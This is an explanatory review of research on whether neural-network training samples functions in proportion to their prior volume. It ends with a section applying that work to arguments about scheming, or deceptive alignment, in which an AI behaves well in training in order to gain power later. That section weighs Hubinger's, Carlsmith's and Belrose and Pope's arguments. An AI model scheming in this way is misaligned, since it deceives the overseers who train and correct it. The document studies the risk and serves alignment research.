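Random sampling performs worse than both training methods in every cell. Full-batch gradient descent also outperforms SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the randomness of small batches doesn't explain training's advantage here.

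Wider networks had better typical accuracy in five of six cases, and in the sixth the difference was only 0.1 points. Extra depth helped in some cases and hurt in others. Peleg and Hein had found no benefit from either width or depth in random networks. Pakman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the particular networks and datasets, which seems likely given how much these effects vary between studies.

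### Whether the gap closes

On MNIST, the gap between random sampling and full-batch gradient descent for the base network falls from 30.2 points at 30 images to 13.5 at 600. All six combinations of dataset and network show a smaller gap at 600 images than at 30, for both training methods. Pakman and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the advantage of SGD "diminishes" with more data, but in the full paper that it "generally diminishes". The full paper's wording is more accurate, because most of the change happens before 300 images. Between 300 and 600, the gap to SGD grows slightly in three of the six combinations, though by less than the variation between training runs.

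A gap in percentage points is also a poor measure of how the two methods compare, because it has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. If more data halved each method's error, the gap would halve too, but the ratio of the errors would stay the same. The next table gives that ratio, the error of random sampling divided by the error of full-batch gradient descent.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
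|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 1.73 | 1.99 | 2.17 |
| MNIST, deeper | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.87 |
| MNIST, wider | 1.71 | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.56 |

By this measure, training's advantage grows with more data on MNIST and shrinks on Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST result is less clear when SGD is the comparison, because the ratio then falls from 1.62 to 1.37 for the base network but rises from 1.65 to 1.80 for the wider one.

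Part of the decline on Fashion-MNIST comes from the training method. When the number of images doubled from 300 to 600, the test accuracy of full-batch gradient descent went from 76.5% to 76.4% on the base network and from 72.8% to 71.0% on the deeper one, while random sampling gained four or five points on both. Gradient descent may have failed to benefit from the extra data because it optimises binary weights poorly. In that case, random sampling would catch up even if training had not become any more like it.

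Typical networks were bound to improve anyway, by the reasoning behind the guarantee for Guess and Check. A network with accuracy Q fits n independent training images with probability Qⁿ, so if g₀(Q) is the volume at accuracy Q before any training data, the volume that still fits after n images is on average

$$g_n(Q) \approx g_0(Q)\,Q^n$$

Thirty training images raise the volume of networks that are 90% accurate, relative to networks that are 75% accurate, by a factor of about 240, and 600 images raise it by a factor of about 10⁴⁷. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports a related effect for individual minima, where those that generalise well can start out very small and become relatively large as the training set grows. These effects don't depend on how SGD behaves, so with enough data the gap in percentage points would close even if SGD never sampled functions in proportion to their volume.

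A more direct test would measure how rare the trained networks are among all those that fit. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak in log g becomes sharper with more data in every case, so networks at a given distance from it become rarer. Near the peak the curve is roughly a parabola, so the drop in log g is proportional to the curvature times the square of the distance. The MNIST base network's gap shrank by a factor of 2.24 between 30 and 600 images, so a fivefold rise in curvature would leave the trained networks as rare at 600 images as at 30. The experiment cannot show how their rarity changed, because in 15 of the 18 cases the test accuracy of full-batch gradient descent was more than ten points above the peak and therefore outside the range the walk covered.

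### Whether data size reconciles the results

Pakman and colleagues place the work of Yang and colleagues in the "high sample regime", but that description doesn't fit Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment, which used 250 training images. In that experiment, random sampling scored eight points higher than training. Pakman and colleagues used 300 images and found that random sampling scored 6.5 to 16.6 points lower, so the number of images cannot fully explain the different results.

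The number of weights per training image is a more promising explanation. Yang and colleagues' digit classifier had 1.4, compared with at least 127 in the binary networks. Their other results also fit this explanation, since the advantage of typical networks was slight on the polymer task, with about 86 weights per example, and absent in the widest spiral network, with about 4,000. But the pattern does not hold within the binary experiments, where doubling the number of weights at 600 images made the gap to full-batch gradient descent smaller on MNIST and larger on Fashion-MNIST.

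SGD may also do unusually badly on very small networks. A classifier with 362 weights gives it few parameters to adjust, so the 68% accuracy could reflect poor training as much as the quality of the typical solution. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely, but such networks may still be hard to train by any gradient method.

The two groups also sorted networks differently. Pakman and colleagues counted every network with no training errors, while Yang and colleagues compared networks at equal training loss. On the MNIST task used by Yang and colleagues, the accuracy of typical networks rose as the loss fell. A low loss requires confident correct answers, so choosing networks by loss already selects for something that training also produces. Chiang and colleagues' comparison at equal normalised loss has the same problem. Zhang counted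 spiral networks by training accuracy and reports that the favoured ones generalise well, but compares them with trained networks only at equal loss. Sorting the binary networks by loss as well as by accuracy would show how much of the conflict comes from the sorting method.

### Binary weights and larger datasets

Binary weights make exact counting meaningful, but they may exaggerate the difference between trained and typical networks. In the spin-glass models discussed earlier, typical solutions are isolated and successful algorithms avoid them, but these models apply best to discrete weights. Networks with continuous weights may have fewer isolated solutions, in which case training could produce networks closer to the typical ones.

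The sampler would also have trouble reaching isolated groups of fitting networks. A walker that rejects every network with more than five training errors can move between two groups only if a path of nearly fitting networks connects them. Limiting the range of test accuracy removes more of the possible paths, and the sampler would miss a second peak outside that range. Pakman and colleagues ran one case, the deeper network with 30 MNIST images, four times to show how much the estimates vary. These repeated runs measure the noise in the method but would not reveal a region that every run had missed.

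The range of data sizes is also small. The largest, 600 images, is 1% of either dataset's full training set, and three sizes are too few to establish the shape of a curve. Extrapolating to the full 60,000 images shows how little they determine. If the base network's error rates kept falling along the straight lines, on logarithmic axes, that join their values at 30 and 600 images, random sampling would have an error of 5.0% on MNIST, about three times the 1.6% of full-batch gradient descent. On Fashion-MNIST the errors would be nearly equal, at 10.5% and 10.0%.

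Mingard and colleagues found closer agreement with larger training sets, which favours convergence, but they used two classes and estimated the posterior from infinitely wide networks. No one has measured the density of states for a finite network on training sets of that size.

Pakman and colleagues interpret their result as a shift in the relative influence of the optimiser's bias and the architecture's bias towards simple functions. With little data, the networks that fit it vary widely, and the optimiser's bias favours unusually good ones. With more data, the architecture's bias matters more, and they regard the growing volume of good solutions as a large-scale consequence of that bias. On this view, the sharper peaks reflect probability concentrating on a limited set of functions that fit the data.

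Simplicity bias may well be why g₀(Q) is large enough at high accuracies for random sampling to work at all. But the sharpening of the peak is weak evidence for this explanation, because the factor Qⁿ bends the curve of log g more strongly as n grows, whatever kind of function the architecture is biased toward. The experiment recorded the accuracy of the fitting networks but not their complexity. A direct test would measure the complexity of the networks near the peak and repeat the count with an architecture that has a weaker simplicity bias.

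## Tests on larger networks and language models

Pakman and colleagues counted far beyond what random guessing can reach, but only up to 600 images and about 150,000 binary weights. Large language models have billions of weights and learn from vast amounts of text. The direct tests don't work at that size, so researchers have measured related quantities instead. These results provide information about the geometry of weight space, but they don't show how often training reaches each function.

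### Why the original test does not scale up

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To count functions, an experimenter could record the model's most likely next token at fixed positions in a text. Suppose that 80% of separately trained models share the same most likely token at each position, independently of the other positions. The most common string for 100 positions would then appear about once in five billion runs, each of which requires training a whole language model. With ten positions, it would appear in 11% of runs, but ten tokens show very little about what a model does.

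Estimating the posterior is no easier, because random weights have practically no chance of predicting text well and the Gaussian process needs a kernel value for every pair of training inputs. A training text with a billion positions would require about 10¹⁸ values.

The 0-1 posterior also becomes undefined when two training documents begin with the same words and then diverge. It contains only networks that make no training errors, and no function that returns a single next token can get both documents right, so P(S) is zero. A posterior based on the loss would avoid this problem, but it would depend on the chosen temperature, which was the subject of the dispute over cold posteriors.

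A language model's output also becomes part of its next input, so small differences build up. If two models have a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each step, they have less than a 1% chance of writing the same 500-token answer. The small classifiers gave a single label to each input, so tests on them could not detect this buildup.

Developers usually train a language model in stages, beginning with predicting a large body of text (pretraining), and each later stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced. In the classifier tests, the prior is the distribution of random starting weights. A later training stage has only one starting setting of the weights, so defining the prior the same way would give one function probability 1 and all others 0. A useful version of the hypothesis for these stages would need a different prior, perhaps one that favours weights close to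 the pretrained ones.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, also has no fixed training set. The model learns from text it has generated, so once two runs begin to differ, they train on different data. There is then no single training set $S$ on which to condition $P_B(f|S)$.

None of this shows that prior volume has no effect on which functions language model training finds, but any conclusion about language models from the classifier tests is an extrapolation. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorisation, width and depth change the results of random sampling in opposite directions. Large language models are both wider and deeper than the networks in the direct tests, which makes a simple extrapolation risky.

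### The volume around one trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose start from one trained network, the anchor, and estimate the probability that random initial weights would land in the region around it where behaviour stays nearly the same. They call this probability the local volume, and it is defined for a network of any size.

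They measure the change in behaviour by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the anchor gives token i the probability pᵢ and the altered network gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

averaged over a set of inputs. Because it uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The main experiments allow a divergence of up to 0.01 nats. For comparison, a forecast of 57% heads for a fair coin is about 0.01 nats from the truth.

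The algorithm picks a random direction u in weight space and searches for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the limit. It repeats this for many directions, usually 100, and combines the results:

$$V = A_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[\int_0^{r(u)} \rho(\theta^* + ru)\, r^{n-1}\,dr\right]$$

Here θ* is the anchor, n is the number of weights, ρ is the density of the initialisation distribution, and Aₙ is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The factor rⁿ⁻¹ accounts for the larger volume of thin shells further from the centre. The method counts only points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without leaving the region.

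Scherlis and Belrose estimate a local volume of about one in 10^(360 million) for Pythia 31M, a small language model. Spread over about 31 million weights, that is nearly 12 orders of magnitude, or 39 bits, per weight. An ordinary file can store the network with fewer bits, at 32 per weight. Either the estimate is far too low, or many of the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the initialisation distribution, or both.

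The estimate is probably too low because there are so many dimensions. With a million weights, a direction with a radius 1% longer than another contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much volume, so the average depends almost entirely on the longest radii, which a small random sample is likely to miss. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the rest. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.1. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit its radius, so nearly every sampled radius is close to 0.014. With 31 million weights, a typical estimate of this ellipsoid's volume would be too low by about 26 million orders of magnitude.

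To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample more often from directions that appear flat, then correct for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they find these directions using the record of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam already keeps. This gave larger estimates for Pythia and for an image classifier. The chance of overestimating a volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m), so a larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate. They still don't know how far the estimates are from the true volumes.

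The estimate is a lower bound only for the region as the paper defines it. For Pythia, the divergence measurement used 20 passages containing 10,926 tokens in total. Some weights affect only words that never occur in those passages, so they could change without affecting the measured divergence. A longer and more varied test would make the region smaller.

Pythia's local volume fell quickly at the start of training and then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. Networks from early in training had larger volumes but predicted text worse, so a large volume is not by itself a sign of good generalisation. When using volume to judge generalisation, it makes sense to compare only networks that fit the training data about equally well.

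Scherlis and Belrose made such a comparison using a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" a second copy by adding a term to its loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss but generalised worse. It also ended with a smaller local volume, even when they measured its behaviour only on clean training images. Its volume was larger than the other network's for much of training, but fell below it after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the ordinary test images and the poison images also moved sharply apart.

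The volume hypothesis predicts this, since a solution that fits the data but generalises badly occupies less space. But ordinary training could also miss the poisoned solution because the optimiser is biased against it for some other reason. The experiment measures the sizes of the two regions, not how often ordinary training would reach either one.

### Volume and the size of the dataset

Poisoned networks are deliberately bad, but *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, by Fan, Sandlund and Ko, compares ordinary trained networks with better ones trained on more data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so training on those 60 images could in principle have found it.

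A fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units reached 67.5% test accuracy when trained on 60 images and 97.7% when trained on all 60,000. The volume around each solution was then measured, using only the 60 images to calculate the loss. The measured region contains all the weights that a straight line from the trained network can reach while the loss stays below 0.1, and 500 directions were sampled. This volume depends on the training loss, whereas the volume for Pythia depends on how far the outputs move from the anchor's outputs.

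The network trained on 60 images had the larger volume, although it generalised much worse. In a similar comparison on CIFAR10, the network trained on little data again had the larger volume, but its test accuracy was 19.7%, against 52.8% for the network trained on the full dataset. The result supports the volume hypothesis's claim that training favours larger regions, since training found the larger one, but counts against its claim that larger regions hold better solutions.

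Fan and colleagues conclude that more data improves generalisation by shrinking the regions that were previously large. On MNIST, the largest radius they found fell roughly as the number of training images to the power −0.18, so ten times as much data reduces the radius by about a third. Because the network has about 235,000 weights, this reduces the region's volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. For the fully connected network on CIFAR10, the exponent was −0.34. These exponents also depend on the loss limit. With a limit of 0.01, the MNIST exponent was −0.26.

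When the amount of data stayed fixed, larger volumes tended to go with better generalisation, though the relationship was noisy. Small batches and an optimiser designed to find flat regions both led to larger volumes and higher test accuracy on MNIST. Adding mislabelled examples usually reduced the volume, and on MNIST and CIFAR10 about 3% extra mislabelled data was enough to have a noticeable effect. The relationship between volume and accuracy therefore depends on why the networks differ, since a network can have a small volume because it has memorised wrong labels or because it has learned from more correct examples.

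Training did not always favor large regions. On a spiral classification task and on addition modulo 97, training with enough data sometimes found a solution with a smaller volume than solutions found with even more data. The differences were about as large as the variation between random starts, so they may not be meaningful. Fan and colleagues also suggest that many small solutions of the same kind could together have more volume than a single large one.

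When Fan and colleagues extended training on modular addition from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply, a delayed improvement known as grokking, and volume fell steadily. If training simply drifted towards larger regions among solutions with equal loss, volume should have risen. Fan and colleagues reply that larger regions come first because they are easier to find. That is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend on training time, which the Bayesian posterior does not include. The optimiser, AdamW, also pulls weights towards zero, which a volume based only on the training loss ignores.

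### One region or many

A local volume covers only one of the regions that make up a function's prior volume. If one function occupies a single region of volume 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and another occupies 10²⁰⁰ separate regions of volume 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰ each, the first has a local volume 10¹⁰⁰ times larger than the second, but its total volume is smaller by the same factor.

Some of these extra regions are easy to count, such as the roughly 10²⁶⁴⁰ equivalent arrangements of a layer with 1,024 hidden units. They are a small correction for Pythia, since even a thousand such layers would add only about 2.6 million orders of magnitude to an estimate of 360 million. This correction also largely cancels out when the networks being compared have the same architecture. Regions where networks reach the same behaviour by different internal methods are difficult to count, because a local measurement gives no information about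 how many exist.

The regions in these studies don't correspond exactly to functions in the earlier sense either. A change of 0.01 nats can alter which token is most likely if two are nearly tied, so a single region can include several functions. A region defined by training loss can include networks whose outputs differ widely on new inputs.

Even a perfect measurement of total volume would supply only half of the comparison. For two regions A and B, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds of ending training in one rather than the other as

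$$\ln\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} = \ln\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \ln\frac{d(A)}{d(B)}$$

where μ₀ is the probability of a region under random initialisation, and d is the average factor by which training raises or lowers that probability. If training samples in proportion to volume among solutions that fit equally well, the second term is zero. The local estimates concern only the first term.

Scherlis and Belrose propose hypotheses weaker than exact Bayesian sampling. One is that training chooses between basins in proportion to their volume, even if it favours particular weights within each basin. Another allows the second term to be nonzero as long as the first is larger. This would be enough to make volume a useful guide, but testing it still requires measuring the second term. They suggest doing so by estimating how many starting points lead to a given final behaviour.

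### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models with redundant parameters, offers another way to compare regions. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient. If V(c) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most c, then, leaving aside logarithmic factors,

$$V(c) \propto c^{\lambda} \quad \text{as } c \to 0$$

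The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, the rate at which the volume shrinks as the loss limit is lowered. It equals half the number of weights in a regular model and can be smaller in others, according to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), which applies the theory to models that predict sequences.

An example with two weights shows the difference. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below c fill a disc of area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead w₁², and w₂ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, they fill a strip of area 4√c, so λ is 1/2. Reducing c by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10, because a lower coefficient means that fewer weights have to be set precisely.

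The coefficient matters to a Bayesian learner because adding data has an effect similar to tightening the limit. Among regions that fit equally well, the posterior probability of each is roughly proportional to Cn^(−λ) when the number of examples n is large, where C depends on the region's shape and prior density. If region A's coefficient is 5 lower than region B's, going from a thousand examples to a million raises A's probability relative to B's by a factor of 10¹⁵. But if B's constant is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger, A will not become as probable as B until n reaches 10²⁰⁰. When data are limited, comparing coefficients is therefore no substitute for measuring volumes.

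Critics also object that a low coefficient need not belong to a simple function. For example, a model with one weight w could output (1 − w⁴)h(x), where h is a very complicated function with values of about 1 in size. The model computes h at w = 0 and outputs zero everywhere at w = 1. Its output stays within a squared error of 10⁻⁸ of h for any weight between about −0.1 and 0.1, but to stay equally close to the zero function near w = 1, the weight must be within about 0.000025 of 1. The coefficient is 1/8 for the complicated function and 1/2 for the simple one, so with enough data it is easier for this model to learn the complicated function precisely.

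Defenders reply that the coefficient measures how hard it is to specify a function within a particular model, and was never meant as a measure of complexity for all models. They also argue that real networks are unlike such contrived examples. If a narrow network can compute the target, a wider one has more units than it needs. An extra unit whose outgoing weights are zero can have any incoming weights, and this freedom lowers the coefficient. Functions that are simple, in the sense that small networks can compute them, should therefore tend to have low coefficients.

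The reply is plausible, but it depends on a fact about neural networks that isn't part of the general theory. So the objection succeeds against the claim that the theory alone explains generalisation, but it doesn't count against using the coefficient to study a particular architecture. The example also applies to volume, because a map from weights to functions can assign the most volume to complicated functions.

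Researchers estimate the coefficient for language models, though nobody knows its true value for a large transformer. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates it to the length of a compressed description of the model and uses the compressibility of Pythia models as an independent check on the estimates. This check helps show that the estimates measure a real property of the trained network, but it does not test the theory's assumption that the optimiser samples from the posterior.

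Scherlis and Belrose's estimates of Pythia's local volume seem to conflict with studies of the learning coefficient λ. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the KL limit c, volume changed at about the rate expected of a regular model, where λ is half the number of weights n. The other studies find lower values. Scherlis and Belrose suggest the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of training loss, or from the Gaussian prior. Their sampling method could also produce this result. Nearly every random direction includes some movement along a steep axis, so the radius in that direction shrinks as √c even if many other axes are flat. The estimated volume would then fall as c^(n/2) whatever the true coefficient was.

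### What untrained transformers express

Large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. We can test whether their prior favours simple functions, as the priors of small ReLU networks do. The test is possible at full size because it only requires running untrained networks.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared random transformers with random LSTMs, mostly on strings of 20 bits. They measured complexity by average sensitivity to single-bit changes. With large random weights, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to have very low sensitivity. With a standard initialisation, both had low sensitivity, but transformers still had lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

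The difference remained after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both fitted the labels, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity. In other experiments, where the target depended on only a few input bits and 10% of the training labels were wrong, the transformers generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs overfitted.

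This is good evidence that architectures with different priors learn different functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not compare the frequencies of individual functions, so they did not test proportional sampling. They cite the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found in other networks to argue that trained transformers could inherit the bias of random ones.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, traced the bias towards simple functions to particular components of a network. They gave networks random weights and measured how rapidly the outputs varied across a grid of inputs and how well those outputs compressed. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed all the networks towards simple functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer, stopped large weights from making the functions more complex. Multiplying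 internal signals together, as attention does, increased complexity. Transformers contain all three components, and untrained ones generated sequences of low complexity. That complexity changed with the architecture, so simplicity depends on a network's design and is not a property of all neural networks.

A recent theorem gives a stronger result for very long inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, consider transformers with L layers and D values in each internal representation. They require every answer to clear a fixed margin of confidence. With probability 1, a random transformer that classifies strings in this way has at least

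$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of length N whose label no single-bit change can alter, once N is large enough. Parity has no such strings, and neither does the function that copies the first bit, because changing that bit always changes the answer. The weights that compute either function correctly at all lengths therefore have a total prior volume of zero.

Yet transformers do learn to copy the first bit in strings of moderate length. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only above some unknown length. With 256 values per representation and six layers, the formula gives about N¹⁶. For 100-bit strings, that exceeds the number of possible strings, so the guarantee cannot hold at that length. The theorem also assumes that layer normalisation can divide by numbers arbitrarily close to zero. Practical versions add a small constant to prevent this. Kövér and colleagues prove that,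 with the constant, no transformer can keep computing any non-constant function with a fixed margin as strings grow longer. This limit is so strict that it has little bearing on the lengths people use.

The experiments are more informative about ordinary inputs. Random transformers were insensitive on most strings under four kinds of initialisation, and this bias remained after training. Trained transformers reproduced the sensitivity pattern of copying the first bit but not that of parity, which small fully connected networks had also struggled to learn.

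These Boolean tasks are far from natural language. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, studied next-token prediction in untrained models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They fed random sequences to a GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion weights and recorded the token it gave the highest probability of coming next. For one random start and sequences of 1,024 tokens, the same token ranked first 10.2% of the time, about 5,000 times as often as it would if tokens were chosen uniformly. With another random start, a different token ranked first most often.

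The effect was much weaker in a small model based on LLaMA-2, where the most frequent token accounted for only 0.06% to 0.09% of predictions. If 50,000 tokens were equally likely, the most frequent would account for about 0.04% of 10,000 predictions by chance. Li and colleagues' claim that the preference is highly consistent across architectures is therefore too strong. In the GPT-2 models, however, many unrelated inputs lead to the same output, much as small random classifiers tend to give most inputs the same label.

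Li and colleagues also report that traces of the initial preference survive extensive training, clearly enough to identify which random start a model came from. This is a problem for the account in which noisy training runs long enough to become independent of its starting point and settle into the posterior. $P_{\text{SGD}}$ could still match $P_B$ even if each run depends on its starting point, because $P_{\text{SGD}}$ averages over all starting points. Checking this would mean training many language models that differ only in their random start and comparing the spread of their behaviour with posterior samples, which nobody can yet draw.

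## What the results imply about the goals a trained AI adopts

A developer may train an AI to pursue one goal and get an AI that has a different goal but behaves just as well throughout training. One much-discussed case is scheming (also called deceptive alignment), in which an AI behaves well in training to gain power later. A schemer and an AI with the intended goal do equally well in training, so any prediction about which one training will produce has to rest on the inductive bias. If that bias mostly reflects prior volume, the experiments on small classifiers might seem to settle much of the question.

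### The argument from volume to scheming

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training ends at each function that fits the training data about as often as the function's prior volume predicts.
2. Prior volume follows simplicity, so simpler functions are more likely.
3. Among capable AIs that do equally well in training, schemers are simpler or more numerous than AIs with the intended goal.
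4. Training therefore probably produces a schemer.

The experiments address only the first two premises. They test premise 1 directly on small networks, and the results roughly agree with it on clean data but clearly disagree when the labels are noisy or the training set is tiny.

Premise 2 has good support in one direction, since functions with large volumes tend to be simple. But the argument needs the opposite direction, because it infers that schemers have a large volume from the claim that they are simple. That inference may be wrong, since parity has a very short description but networks rarely express it.

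No experiment has tested premise 3. The classifiers had no goals and no knowledge of being in training, so none of them could scheme.

### Path dependence

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) uses the work of Mingard and colleagues to support one of two pictures of training, low path dependence, in which similar training runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early on. In the other picture, high path dependence, the result depends on the order in which a network acquires its abilities, so different runs can end at very different functions.

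Hubinger also counts grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the network eventually finds the exact solution whatever it did before. His evidence for high path dependence includes the finding that copies of BERT, a language model, sometimes generalised completely differently after the same further training. He considers both plausible but leans slightly towards low path dependence.

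The volume experiments support low path dependence less than he suggests. They compare the probabilities of functions, not of a particular final set of weights as he describes, and a million runs on MNIST ended at hundreds of different functions. Proportional sampling predicts how often each function appears over many runs, but individual runs can still differ. If two functions each had half of the posterior probability, two independent samples would be different functions half the time. The differences between the BERT copies are therefore also compatible with proportional sampling.

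A more informative test would change the early part of training, for example by presenting the same examples in a different order, and check whether each final function still appeared as often as before. If it did, the training path would not affect the probability of each function, even though individual runs varied.

This affects the debate because Hubinger has a separate argument for scheming under high path dependence, which does not use volume. It begins with a network that has learned proxies, rough stand-ins for the intended goal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the right-hand edge during training, and the network learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. As training becomes harder, the proxies cause errors, while the network learns more about the world and about its own training. Gradient descent could then improve the network in several ways:

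- It could correct the proxies until they match the intended goal exactly. Hubinger expects this to take many steps, each worth less than the last.
- It could replace the proxies with a pointer to the network's own knowledge of what the developers want. Every small error in the pointer would still cost performance.
- It could turn the proxies into long-term goals. An AI that aims to collect coins far into the future, and understands its training, has a reason to do whatever training rewards for now.

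Hubinger considers the last change the shortest and the most immediately rewarding, so he expects gradient descent to find it. Robert Kirk objects in a comment on the talk that the change may not be small, because the network has to be able to plan over long periods and some proxies make sense only within one task. If training sampled functions exactly in proportion to volume, this dispute would have no bearing on how often schemers appear, because path length would not affect the odds.

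### Counting goals and weighing them by volume

Premise 3 often takes the form of a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applies this to training. An AI without a hidden motive needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to seek high reward during training.

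Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody which argues that training should produce networks that overfit, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalise. A network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, about 10^(430,096,561) functions get all 992 right. Nearly all of these do badly on other problems, yet trained networks generalise.

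The parody works against any argument in which every function has the same probability, but not against one that weighs functions by volume, because the two weightings give different answers. If every function that fits the training data were equally likely, accuracy on the MNIST test images would be at chance. The posterior, which weighs those functions by volume, had an average error below 2%. Even Guess and Check on 16 images was about 83% accurate.

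The unit with two weights shows the difference on a small scale. It is trained on the input (1,0) with label 1 and then tested on (1,1). Four strings of labels fit the training example, and half of them give label 1 to (1,1), so counting them equally gives that label a probability of 1/2. The unit can express only three of the four strings, and two of those give label 1, which raises the probability to 2/3. Weighting the three by volume raises it to 3/4.

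Volume also avoids a problem that Belrose and Pope identify in the principle of indifference, the rule that each possibility should get equal probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting "make paperclips" as one goal gives it one share, but counting red, blue and green paperclips as separate goals gives it three. Volumes add up, so dividing a group of functions more finely leaves its total unchanged. Volume also doesn't need the principle of indifference, because the developer draws the starting weights from a known distribution. Premise 1, that training preserves those proportions among the functions that fit, remains uncertain.

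The parody therefore doesn't refute a version of the scheming argument based on volume, but that version can no longer rely on the number of possible goals. Suppose that all networks with the intended goal have a total volume of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and that there are 10²⁰ scheming goals. If each scheming goal has a volume of 2⁻³⁰⁰, the intended goal is about 13 billion times as likely as all the scheming goals together. If the number of scheming goals stays the same but each has a volume of 2⁻²⁵⁰, schemers are about 90,000 times as likely as networks with the intended goal.

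Hubinger's talk shows how easily the two approaches get mixed up. He compares three kinds of well-behaved AI to people who follow the Bible for different reasons. Jesus Christ shares God's values, Martin Luther wants to follow whatever the Bible turns out to say, and Blaise Pascal obeys to avoid hell. Hubinger says there is essentially one Christ, more Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, since a Pascal can care about anything. But a single function corresponds to an enormous number of weight settings, so we can't infer volume from there being one Christ. In later exchanges, defenders of the argument say it was always about the space of weights or programs, where simpler specifications leave more bits free to take any value. That is the right space for the argument, but nobody has done the count there.

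Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which Belrose and Pope also quote. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so unless we have a further account of how training works, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope answer that the same argument could have been made about overfitting. This is a fair warning about the method, but it does not show that schemers are unlikely. Since training avoids overfitting, we know it favours functions with some property, perhaps simplicity, which is an obvious candidate, but we don't learn whether schemers also have that property.

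### How simple a schemer would be

Hubinger makes the comparison by dividing an AI into a world model, a planning procedure, and a goal. He assumes that all capable AIs need about the same world model and planner, so only the goal differs in complexity. An AI with the intended goal has to store a full description of that goal, while a schemer can store something much simpler, such as "gold coins", and work out during each run how the developers want it to behave. The schemer's advantage grows as the intended goal becomes more complex.

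If a goal's volume halved with each extra bit of description, a 1,000-bit intended goal would be about 10²⁹⁵ times less likely than a 20-bit scheming goal. But Kirk points out that the schemer also needs a full description of the training objective, because it has to know what to imitate. That description would be part of its world model, and an AI with the intended goal could use the same description and store only a pointer to it. Picking out one concept from a million takes about 20 bits, which would leave the two AIs equally complex.

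Hubinger already considers AIs that use a pointer, the Luthers, and argues that it is hard to make the pointer refer to exactly the right thing. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a human raises the duckling. The disagreement is about how a particular network would represent the developers' intentions, and the volume experiments provide no evidence about that.

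Belrose and Pope doubt that a network would store its goal in a separate place. They argue that keeping the planner general enough to serve any goal is inefficient, and that training usually does better by adapting the whole network to its task. They regard an AI's goals as descriptions of its patterns of behaviour. If they are right, a goal that is short to state in English, such as "gold coins", might not correspond to a small change in the weights.

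They also parody the simplicity argument, arguing that a preference for simplicity should favour overfitting because an overfitting network could compute something as simple as a constant outside the training set. This parody is weaker than the first because the complete function has to match the training labels and be constant everywhere else, and specifying where it switches can take a long description. The experiments on simplicity measured the complexity of the complete function, including the training inputs.

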